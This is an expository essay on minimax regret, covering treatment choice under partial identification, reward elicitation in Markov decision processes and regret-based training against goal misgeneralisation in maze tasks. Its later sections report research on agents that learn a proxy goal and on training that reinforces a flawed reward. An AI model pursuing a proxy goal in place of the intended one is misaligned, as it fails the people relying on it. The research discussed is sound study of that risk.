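Economists have studied this situation most closely under the name *treatment choice*. A planner must adopt or reject a new policy, such as a drug or a school-building programme, and knows only that its average effect lies between the bounds $L$ and $U$. If $L$ is negative and $U$ is positive, the data don't show which option is better. Most of the case for minimax regret comes from this work, although researchers also use the rule to train agents whose goals are uncertain.

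### Bounds from missing outcomes

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot is better than the current one. Half of its users volunteer for a trial. The company gives each volunteer one of the two versions at random and asks for a rating from 0 to 10, and the new version scores 2 points higher on average. The other half of the users rate nothing. They might like the new version up to 10 points more than the old one, or up to 10 points less. The average effect over all users therefore lies between

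$$\tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(-10) = -4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(2) + \tfrac12(10) = +6.$$

This is the range from the earlier example of the untested change. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (Kido, 2023) gives the general formula for such trials, in which the width of the range depends on the share of people who stay out. The company is worse off if it runs no trial and has ratings only from users who chose their own version. The range is then always 10 points wide and always includes zero, so the company can never tell from the ratings alone which version is better.

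Assumptions can narrow a range considerably. In an example from Manski, the records of three clinicians put a treatment's survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we assume the true rate is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Both limits come from the two wider ranges.

### The share that balances the two losses

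Set the value of the current version at 0, and let $u$ be the true average effect of the new one. If the company gives the new version to a share $p$ of its users, it gains $pu$ per user. When $u$ is positive, the best choice would have been to give it to everyone, so the regret is $u(1-p)$. When $u$ is negative, the best choice would have been to give it to nobody, and the regret is $-up$. Each loss is largest at one end of the range, so

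$$\text{largest regret} = \max\{\,U(1-p),\; -Lp\,\}.$$

Raising $p$ lowers the first term and raises the second. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

$$U(1-p) = -Lp \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{U}{U-L}.$$

If the new version's effect lies between −4 and +6 points per user, giving it to 60% of users minimizes the largest possible regret, which is then 2.4 points per user. The largest possible regret is 4 if everyone gets the new version and 6 if nobody does.

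No other share can guarantee less than 2.4. To see why, suppose the effect is +6 with probability 0.4 and −4 with probability 0.6. These are the odds an opponent would set, because they make the expected effect zero and leave the company nothing to gain by leaning either way. Every share then has the same expected regret:

$$0.4 \times 6(1-p) + 0.6 \times 4p = 2.4.$$

A share whose regret averages 2.4 over the two cases must have a regret of at least 2.4 in one of them.

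Opocher suggests thinking of regret as compensation. If the company had to repay users for every wrong assignment, the largest regret would be the most it could owe.

The formula uses both ends of the range. For a change worth between −0.01 and +600, which maximin would reject, the share is 99.998 per cent. For one worth between −4 and +0.1, it is 2.4 per cent. Manski also gives a version for two options that are both uncertain. If A lies between $L_A$ and $U_A$ and B between $L_B$ and $U_B$, the share for B is

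$$\frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}.$$

If the current version were worth between −1 and +1 instead of exactly 0, the new version's share would fall from 60 to 58 per cent.

Planners who cannot mix options choose based on the midpoint of the range. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) extends this to policies that can differ across kinds of people. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, its rule assigns treatment to a kind of person when the midpoint of the bounds for that kind exceeds a cutoff.

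Mixing can also lower the average gain. If the effect is equally likely to be +6 or −4, giving the new version to everyone gains 1 point per user on average, while giving it to 60 per cent gains only 0.6. A company that trusts those odds should give the new version to everyone. The argument for the 60 per cent share applies to a company that has no good reason to believe any particular odds.

### One decision or many users

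Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* that a planner could implement a 60 per cent share by tossing a weighted coin for each person, selecting a fixed fraction of people at random, or tossing one coin for the whole population. The three methods are equivalent in the theory because only expected regret matters there.

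Giving the new version to 60 per cent of users and tossing one weighted coin for everyone can feel very different to the people affected. Suppose the true effect is −4. With a large number of users, the first method loses almost exactly 2.4 points per user. The second loses 4 points per user with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. A coding agent that must decide once whether to install an untested change can randomize only by the second method. Its expected loss is 2.4 points, but it will lose either 4 points or nothing, so the coin does not make the worst outcome any milder. An agent that follows minimax regret without randomizing installs the change, as in the earlier example.

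For a population, the argument for splitting users between versions is the usual one for diversification. It depends on the total value being the sum of the effects on each user, which may not hold if, say, users on different versions edit the same files. Some people will also object to treating similar users differently purely by chance.

### Random error on top of ambiguity

So far the company has known the bounds exactly, but in practice it must estimate them. Suppose it now measures the effect in minutes saved per task. The trial gives an estimate $Y$, which is normally distributed around the true effect on trial users, $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The company assumes the effect on all users is within $k$ minutes of $\mu$. The economist Jörg Stoye analysed this set-up in 2012, and Montiel Olea and colleagues proved general results in 2025 for a large class of problems that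 includes it.

Their first theorem shows that every rule is *admissible* when the bounds include both gains and losses for a range of values of $\mu$. A rule is admissible if no other rule is at least as good in every state and better in some.

To prove this, suppose rule B is never worse than rule A, and take any $\mu$ for which the effect could be a gain or a loss. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so each rule has a single average adoption rate at that $\mu$. To do at least as well as A, B must adopt at least as often as A if the effect is a gain and at most as often if it is a loss. The two rates must therefore be equal, and the same argument works for every $\mu$ in the range. With normal errors, two rules with equal adoption rates throughout such a range must make the same choice for practically every dataset, so B is the same rule as A.

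So even a rule that adopts the new version only when the trial goes badly is admissible. Without partial identification, the only admissible rules in this set-up are those that adopt it when $Y$ is above some cutoff. The theorem needs errors that, like normal ones, can be of any size. If the estimate were always within 1 of $\mu$, and $k$ were also 1, then always tossing a coin would be worse than tossing one only when $Y$ is between −2 and 2 and following the sign of $Y$ otherwise.

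The second theorem supports Savage's complaint about maximin. Never adopting the new version guarantees 0. Any other rule adopts it for some datasets, and with normal errors those datasets can occur even when the new version is worse, so the rule's worst case is below 0. Maximin therefore keeps the current version however good the trial results are. If both options could be arbitrarily bad, maximin usually gives no guidance, because every rule has the same worst case.

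### Why many rules minimise the largest regret

Minimax regret responds to the data. Suppose that $\mu = 0$, so the effect lies between $-k$ and $k$ and the data give no clue to its sign. Adopting half the time then limits regret to $k/2$, and no rule can guarantee less.

To guarantee exactly $k/2$, a rule must not do worse at any other $\mu$. Let $a(\mu)$ be its average adoption rate. The largest possible gain is $k + \mu$, so the regret from failing to adopt can reach

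$$(k+\mu)\,\big(1 - a(\mu)\big).$$

This equals $k/2$ at $\mu = 0$. For it to peak there, its slope must be zero, which requires $a(\mu)$ to rise at a rate of exactly $1/(2k)$ as $\mu$ passes through zero. The obvious rule, which adopts whenever $Y$ is positive, has a slope of $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. That is too steep when

$$k > \sigma\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25\,\sigma.$$

If $\mu$ is then slightly below zero, the obvious rule rejects the new version more than half the time. The effect could still be a gain of almost $k$, in which case the rule's regret exceeds $k/2$. An optimal rule has to respond more gently, so for some values of $Y$ it gives the new version to only a share of users. Many gentle curves have the right height and slope at zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that two of them have regret that never exceeds $k/2$. Any weighted average of the two is also optimal, so there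 are infinitely many optimal rules.

One of the two is a smooth curve:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt{2k^2/\pi - \sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The other is made of straight lines:

$$p = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } Y < -\rho,\\[2pt] \dfrac{Y+\rho}{2\rho} & \text{if } -\rho \le Y \le \rho,\\[6pt] 1 & \text{if } Y > \rho, \end{cases} \qquad\text{where}\quad \rho = k\,\big[1 - 2\,\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)\big].$$

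When the random error is very small, $\rho$ is almost equal to $k$, and the middle line becomes $U/(U-L)$ for the estimated bounds $Y \pm k$. The table shows both rules for $k = 5$.

| Random error $\sigma$ | Estimate $Y$ | Estimated bounds | Straight-line share | Smooth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 to 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | −1 to 9 | 90% | 85% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 to 11 | 100% | 94% |
| 3 | 1 | −4 to 6 | 62% | 65% |
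| 3 | 4 | −1 to 9 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 1 | −4 to 6 | 100% | 100% |

Noisier data lead to less hedging because the noise already makes the decision partly random. At $\sigma = 5$, the bounds are narrow enough relative to the noise that adopting whenever $Y$ is positive becomes optimal again.

### Choosing among the optimal rules

Minimax regret can approve infinitely many rules that recommend different shares for the same data, so critics can fairly question its usefulness. A planner who only wants to minimise the largest regret can pick any of these rules. Most planners also care about other things, and Montiel Olea and colleagues use those other concerns to choose among the rules.

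Many organisations dislike treating people differently at random, so they look for the optimal rule that does so for the fewest datasets. The straight-line rule is the only such rule among those that respond smoothly and symmetrically to the same summary of the data. It also gives the new version to everyone whenever the estimated bounds are entirely positive, whereas the smooth rule withholds it from some users however good the results are, as in the third row of the table.

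The two rules also differ away from the worst case. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare the largest regret of each rule at every value of $\mu$. In their worked example, the straight-line rule does better at almost every value, and its relative advantage grows very quickly as $\mu$ moves away from zero.

Banning randomisation would achieve little. A planner could obey the ban by letting the last decimal place of the data decide, which has the same effect as flipping a coin and is harder to defend. The planner could instead allow only simple cutoff rules, but when the bounds are wide, these rules have a higher maximum regret than necessary.

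The straight-line rule also shows how much ambiguity a planner can ignore. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the estimate is 1. The estimated bounds include losses once $k$ exceeds 1, but the rule still gives the new version to everyone until $k$ reaches about 1.46.

### From theory to data

Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives an exact minimax-regret rule for a broad class of problems and applies it to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The education ministry had scored 293 villages and built primary schools in the 132 with the highest scores. Data from villages close to the cutoff show the effect of a school there, but not much about its effect in villages with lower scores. Yata gets bounds for those villages by assuming a limit on how fast enrolment can change with the score, then uses the rule to decide whether to build schools in the top 20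 per cent of the villages that had missed out. For a plausible range of limits, the rule implies that this would not be cost-effective.

The normal model is only an approximation for data like these. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) show in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* that the approximation is sound in large samples when random error and ambiguity are about equally important. If the dataset is so large that only ambiguity matters, they recommend putting the estimated bounds into the formula for known bounds. Kido cautions that when bounds come from combining several sources, the smallest of several noisy upper bounds tends to be too low, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Kido proves that inserting the estimates directly is not optimal in general for such bounds, and a corrected version did better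 in simulations.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, change the criterion itself. They minimise the largest average *squared* regret, which penalises rules that occasionally lose a lot. The optimal share is then

$$p = \frac{e^{2a\,Y/\sigma}}{1 + e^{2a\,Y/\sigma}},$$

where $a$ is 1.23 if there is no ambiguity and smaller if there is some. This rule always hedges. An estimate one standard error above zero gives a share of 92 per cent at $a = 1.23$ and 73 per cent at $a = 0.5$. Wider bounds therefore push the share towards one half. A planner who fears large losses may prefer this, and it also gives a unique answer.

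All these rules differ from the significance tests that companies and medical researchers commonly use. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that the usual tests allow a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting a treatment and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one, without justification for either figure. The tests also leave out the size of the loss from each mistake. Expected regret includes it, because it is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss. If a new treatment's estimated advantage is 1.5 standard errors above zero and there is little ambiguity, a planner using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level keeps the old treatment, while a planner using minimax regret adopts the new one. This use of minimax regret gives equal weight to harm and missed benefit, so a planner who thinks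 harm is worse would have to weight the two errors differently.

### Options that nobody chooses

Adding an option can change which of the others minimax regret selects, as in Denœux's example of four stocks. The same can happen to the coding agent. Suppose the untested change is worth +6 if it works and −4 if it fails. The agent then discovers that it could instead rebuild the whole configuration, which is worth +5 if the change would have failed and −20 if it would have worked.

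| Option | Change would work | Change would fail | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Install change | 6 | −4 | 4 | 9 |
| Rebuild | −20 | 5 | – | 26 |

Before the discovery, minimax regret without mixing selects the change. Afterwards it selects leaving the configuration alone, even though rebuilding is far too risky to choose. Mixing does not help, because the optimal probability of installing the change still falls from 60 to 10 per cent, while the probability of rebuilding is zero. Neither maximin nor expected value has this problem, because both score each option separately.

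A defender can reply that the new option changes what the agent could have gained. If rebuilding is really available, an agent that installs a failing change has missed a chance to gain 5, and someone who cares about missed chances should count that. The effect is also limited. If an existing option does at least as well as the new one in every state, the best available payoff stays the same, and so does the regret of every existing option. The problem hardly arises for a planner who must adopt or reject one policy, because the menu is fixed in advance.

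The reply is less convincing for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible answers. Its designers must decide which answers count as available, and that decision affects the choice among those the model might actually give. They could avoid this by always measuring shortfalls against the fallback, but the largest shortfall would then be 4 for the change and 0 for the fallback, so the rule would reduce to maximin and select the fallback.

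### Implausible worst cases and sets of priors

In the chatbot trial, the effect can be −4 only if every user who stayed out would rate the old version 10 and the new one 0, which nobody would expect. Opocher notes that critics often object to minimax methods because the cases that determine their guarantees can be very artificial.

The company can respond by making a stronger assumption about the other users. The new version raised the volunteers' ratings by 2 points. If the effect on the other users differs from this by at most 6 points, the overall effect lies between −1 and +5, and the share of users who should get the new version rises from 60 to 83 per cent. If it differs by at most 4 points, the range is 0 to 4 and everyone should get the new version. This makes the worst case more believable, but the decision now depends on an assumption about people who gave no ratings. Opocher also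 suggests recomputing the worst case after the data are collected, using only the possibilities consistent with them.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use a set of priors instead of the worst case alone. In the version for the minutes-saved example, every prior gives equal odds to two values of $\mu$, such as +1 and −1. The priors differ only in how they distribute the effect within $k$ of $\mu$, which the data can never determine. The planner then minimises the largest expected regret over the set.

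The share of users who should get the new version depends on whether the planner does the calculation before or after seeing the data. Let $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$. A planner who chooses a rule before seeing the data has many optimal rules. One of them gives the new version to 65 per cent of users if $Y$ is positive and 35 per cent if it is negative. A planner who waits for the data and then minimises the largest expected regret has a unique answer, and the corresponding shares are 60 and 40 per cent. This planner in effect decides which value of $\mu$ is likelier and applies $U/(U-L)$ to its bounds. With noisier data, at $\sigma = 5$, the early planner adopts the new version for everyone or no one, while the late planner still uses 60 and 40 per cent. The same kind of conflict between early and late choices made free information harmful to the gambler with Ellsberg's urn. A developer who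 fixes a policy before deployment can follow the early planner's rule.

A set of priors can also be too narrow. If the true $\mu$ is 20, the average saving over all users is between 15 and 25 minutes per task. The late planner still withholds it from 40 per cent of users because none of the priors allowed for a $\mu$ that large, and its regret is up to 10 minutes per user.

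## Minimax regret for agents with uncertain rewards or goals

The company in the chatbot trial knew it wanted higher ratings but not which version would get them. An AI system may instead predict the results of its actions well but be unsure what people want, because several reward functions fit the evidence. Minimax regret still applies if we treat each candidate reward function as a possible state of the world.

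Suppose two reward functions, A and B, both fit the data, and the system must choose one of three policies.

| Policy | Value under A | Value under B | Worst value | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Maximin picks policy 3. Every policy except policy 2 has its worst value under B, where no policy can earn more than 2, so maximin gives up 4 points under A to secure 1 point under B. Minimax regret picks policy 1, whose largest regret is 2. If the system can mix policies, using policy 1 in 60 per cent of cases and policy 3 in the rest lowers the largest regret to 1.6.

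As with the robot that avoided lava, maximin's choice depends on where each reward function's zero is set. Adding 100 to every value under B makes A the worst case for all three policies, and maximin then picks policy 1. Regret is a difference between two values, so the constant cancels.

The scale of each reward function does affect regret. If we multiply the values under B by 3, policy 1 could lose 6, and minimax regret switches to policy 3. The candidate reward functions therefore need to use the same units. Developers who fit both functions to raters' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula get a common scale, but only if the formula correctly describes the raters' errors.

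### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to tasks with many steps. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of such a task, the agent is in some situation $s$ at each step and takes an action $a$, which earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next situation. In their setting, the agent knows these probabilities but has only partial information about the rewards, such as a range for each.

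Let $f(s,a)$ measure how often a policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value under rewards $r$ is the sum of $f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, written $f \cdot r$. The minimax-regret policy solves

$$\min_f\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, \max_g\, \big(g \cdot r - f \cdot r\big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains all the possible rewards and $g$ is the rival policy that would have been best. Regan and Boutilier compute it by constraint generation, which builds up a list of test cases, each with one reward function and one rival:

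1. Find the policy whose largest regret over the listed cases is smallest.
2. Search all possible rewards and rivals for the case in which that policy's regret is largest.
3. If the regret in this case is no larger than in the listed ones, stop. Otherwise, add the case to the list and return to step 1.

In the example with three policies and no mixing, suppose the list starts with reward B and rival policy 2. Step 1 selects policy 2, which has no regret in that case. Step 2 then finds reward A, under which policy 1 earns 10 more than policy 2. With both cases on the list, step 1 selects policy 1. No case gives it a regret above 2, so the procedure stops.

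If the largest regret is still too high, the agent can ask the user a *bound query*, such as whether a particular reward is at least 5. Under Regan and Boutilier's "current solution" rule, the agent multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the chosen policy or its worst-case rival would collect that reward, then asks about the reward with the largest product.

| Task | Reward per completion | Completions per hour | Value per hour |
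|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail | 5 to 6 | 1 | 5 to 6 |
| Answering requests | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0 to 10 |
| Archiving | 0 to 20 | 0.1 | 0 to 2 |

Minimax regret selects sorting mail, which could lose 5 per hour if answering requests is worth 10. Archiving has the widest range of possible rewards, but neither sorting mail nor the rival policy of answering requests involves any archiving, so the agent instead asks the user whether answering a request is worth at least 5. If the user says no, sorting mail is certainly the best task and the largest regret falls to 0. If the user says yes, the agent switches to answering requests and can lose at most 1. The reward for archiving remains as uncertain as before, but this doesn't affect the choice.

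Regan and Boutilier's experiments showed that such questions could produce near-optimal policies without a precise specification of the whole reward function. The agent can also use the largest regret to decide when to stop, since another question is not worth asking if the user's effort in answering it outweighs what the agent could still lose.

The calculation can be slow because the second step searches over rewards and rivals together. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier speed it up by considering only policies that are optimal for some possible reward. There are usually too many such policies for this to help much, so a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, uses an approximate set and adds or removes policies as the user answers questions.

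The general problem is hard even with a short list of candidates. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider candidates that can differ in rewards, transition probabilities or both. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the policy must choose one fixed action in each situation.

They also study agents that learn which candidate is true just before starting work. Developers can prepare several policies in advance and use whichever suits the true candidate. In all their test problems, regret fell most when they prepared two policies instead of one, often to near zero. In the example with rewards A and B, preparing policies 1 and 2 removes all regret. Preparing several policies is only useful if someone can identify the right reward before deployment.

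### Goals that look the same in training

So far the agent has known that its reward was uncertain, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose developers train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" produce almost the same behaviour in training. If the mouse later runs skilfully to an empty corner, it shows *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal.

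Such mistakes can be systematic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. The training did not determine these choices, but Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents that had learned to reach one object and later another still valued features of the earlier one.

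In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose training on the situations where the agent's regret is largest. They call each possible situation, such as one maze layout, a *level*. In a maze, the true goal might be to reach the cheese, and the *proxy goal* might be to reach the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible true reward. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

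Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is very small and $\beta$ is large.

### What the two objectives allow

Standard training aims to maximise expected reward over a fixed distribution of levels, but in practice it only gets within some $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the training maximum pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true reward there.

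The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, in a way that loses more than $C$ on distinguishing levels. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, its average loss is at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goals the agent learns more easily.

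The alternative objective is minimax regret, with each level as a possible state of the world. Let $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the expected true reward of policy $\pi$ over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. An adversary chooses $\Lambda$ to make average regret as large as possible, and training minimises that largest regret. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then for *every* distribution over the same levels,

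$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon.$$

The proof relies on the agent seeing which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution over levels is an approximate minimax-regret policy.

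In the choice between two chatbot versions, every option risked a loss, and minimax regret balanced those losses. Here, one policy can avoid regret on every level, and that policy also maximises expected reward. The two objectives differ when the policy is imperfect. An agent can fail completely on a rare enough level and still have high expected reward, whereas minimax regret limits the failure on each level, however rare.

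### Three maze tasks

To train an agent this way, developers need an adversary that finds high-regret levels. Researchers call this approach *unsupervised environment design*, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes it as a game between the agent and a teacher that picks levels. If neither player can improve by changing only its own strategy, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable level.

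Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based training on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Typical training level | Deployment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
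| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys for their own sake too | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. The standard method, domain randomisation, trained on levels drawn from this distribution. The first regret-based method, robust prioritised level replay (PLR), stored 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. The second, ACCEL, also made edited copies of its levels. In the main experiments, these edits could, for example, move walls or the mouse, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

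Both methods need the best possible reward on a level to calculate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both a practical estimate, which was the highest reward the agent had earned on that level, and an "oracle" that computed the true maximum with a graph algorithm.

Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised until about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. These agents did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than simply lacking skill. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did with even fewer. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three tasks even at 1 in 100,000. As the theory predicts, the adversaries usually picked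 distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the training distribution.

Longer training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish task, domain randomisation gradually recovered at a share of 1 in 1,000 when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long for the same number of learning steps, because the adversary also had to test levels.

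In the dish task, the experimenters encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position once. When they encoded the dish only once, domain randomisation was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. This fits Brown and Young's finding that prominent features shape the goals agents learn. The advantage of regret-based training in this task therefore depends partly on a deliberately misleading input.

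### Where regret-based training failed

Every practical version misgeneralised when the share of distinguishing levels fell below some threshold. PLR can only replay levels it has already drawn, so it can't help if distinguishing levels never appear. The main version of ACCEL had the same problem. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let edits move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The guarantee therefore depends on an adversary that can reach distinguishing levels. Some of the trained mice also failed at particular cheese positions.

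The failure was more serious on the keys task, where ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomisation. An agent seldom earns a high reward by chance on a level with only three chests, so the best reward seen so far can be well below what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low, and the adversary picks other levels. ACCEL's greater freedom to create levels seems to have made this bias more damaging.

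*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several other ways to estimate regret, each with its own drawbacks. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its reward to approximate the best possible reward, but the approximation can be bad. FARR trains a new policy for each level it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation when learning is slow. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), bad estimates can also lead the adversary to choose levels where the agent does poorly only because of randomness.

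Minimax regret gives a weaker guarantee when the agent cannot see everything relevant about its level. Two levels might look identical but require different actions, so any policy has a regret of at least 0.3 on one of them. The smallest maximum regret is then 0.3, and a minimax-regret policy may have a regret of up to 0.3 on easier levels where zero was possible. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training then stalls, because the adversary keeps choosing levels on which no improvement is possible. They propose a refined objective that lets the agent keep learning on the other levels.

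### Why maximin does not work here

Training against the worst case may not offer the same protection when a level is unsolvable. A mouse that ignores cheese earns little on distinguishing levels, but every policy earns zero in a maze where the cheese is walled off. If the levels include such a maze and rewards are never negative, every policy has a worst value of zero, so maximin gives the same rank to a mouse that always finds reachable cheese and one that never moves. Reward B had a milder version of this effect in the choice among three policies. Regret on an unsolvable maze is zero, so a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

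Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by changing the adversary's objective from high regret to low reward. In the corner task, about 80 per cent of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable for most training distributions, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. The agents failed even on levels with cheese in the corner, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

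This counts against maximin, but only weakly against the milder pessimism of lower confidence bounds. An agent using those bounds is cautious where it has little evidence, whereas the maximin adversary chose levels where it was known that nothing could be gained.

### A correct reward in rare situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. This holds in their mazes, where the program gives a point for cheese wherever it is. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. Their result therefore applies to ambiguity in what an agent learns from a correct reward, but doesn't show what to do when the reward itself is ambiguous.

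Regret-based training could do harm if the reward is incorrect. Suppose the robot's written reward scores lava the same as dirt because its designer never thought of lava. A robot that goes round the lava takes a longer path, so it has positive regret under the written reward. The adversary would supply more maps with lava until the robot learned to cross it. Ordinary training might have left the robot's behaviour around lava to chance, but this method would find the designer's mistake and train the robot to act on it. A learned reward model carries a similar risk, because a search for levels with high estimated regret will tend to find those where the model overrates some behaviour.

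Developers could include the uncertainty about the reward in the description of each level, so that one version of a maze has reward A and another has reward B. But the agent can't see which version it is in, so it can no longer guarantee zero regret, and minimax regret is again a compromise between possible losses. In the example with three policies, the lowest maximum regret it can guarantee is again 1.6, even if A turns out to be the true reward and policy 1 would have had zero regret.

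Regret should also be considered alongside what would have happened without the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that measuring results against the best possible outcome does not separate missed benefits from harm. A regret of 4 could mean that an agent earned 6 when 10 was possible, or that it lost 4 when doing nothing was best. They propose the value of not deploying the agent as the line between benefit and harm. A mouse that misses the cheese leaves the maze no worse than before, so the maze experiments did not test whether regret-based training prevents damage.

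Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain on rare, distinguishing levels and look for safe behaviour there. One possible method would combine their adversary with Regan and Boutilier's questions. The adversary would find levels on which the candidate rewards favour different actions, and people would judge those levels before the agent trained on them.

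## Whether later feedback can correct a mistake

These positions divide first over whether a system can discover a bad choice and change course. Suppose the system now has to choose 100 times between a fallback worth 0 and a new action worth between −4 and +6. If one trial reveals the new action's value and the system can then return to the fallback, it loses at most 4 by trying the action but can miss out on 600 by never trying it. If the result of a bad trial is permanent, as when an agent corrupts a database that every later task uses, the system can lose 400 by trying the action.

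Suppose an action is worth either +6 or −4 in each of 100 rounds, and $p$ is the chance that it is worth +6. If the system can stop after one bad round, it maximises its expected total by trying the action whenever $p$ is above about 0.7 per cent, since $600p$ then exceeds $4(1-p)$. If a bad trial is permanent, $p$ has to be above 40 per cent, the same threshold as for a single decision, because the possible gain and loss are both 100 times as large.

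Several of the rules ignore whether the trial is reversible. Maximin rejects it in both cases, and maximax accepts it in both. The greedy rule considers only one round at a time. When the chance of +6 is 30 per cent, its best estimate of the action's reward is −1, so it never tries the action, although a single reversible trial would gain 177 on average over the 100 rounds. Minimax regret does take reversibility into account if it covers all 100 rounds and can randomise. It then tries the action with a probability of 99 per cent when the trial is reversible and 60 per cent when it is not.

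### Starting from old data

Many systems start with a log of past behaviour and then keep learning. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study a learner that starts with data from an old policy and then acts for $T$ rounds. They compare its reward with that of the best action and with the old policy's average reward, because a company replacing a working system does not want worse results.

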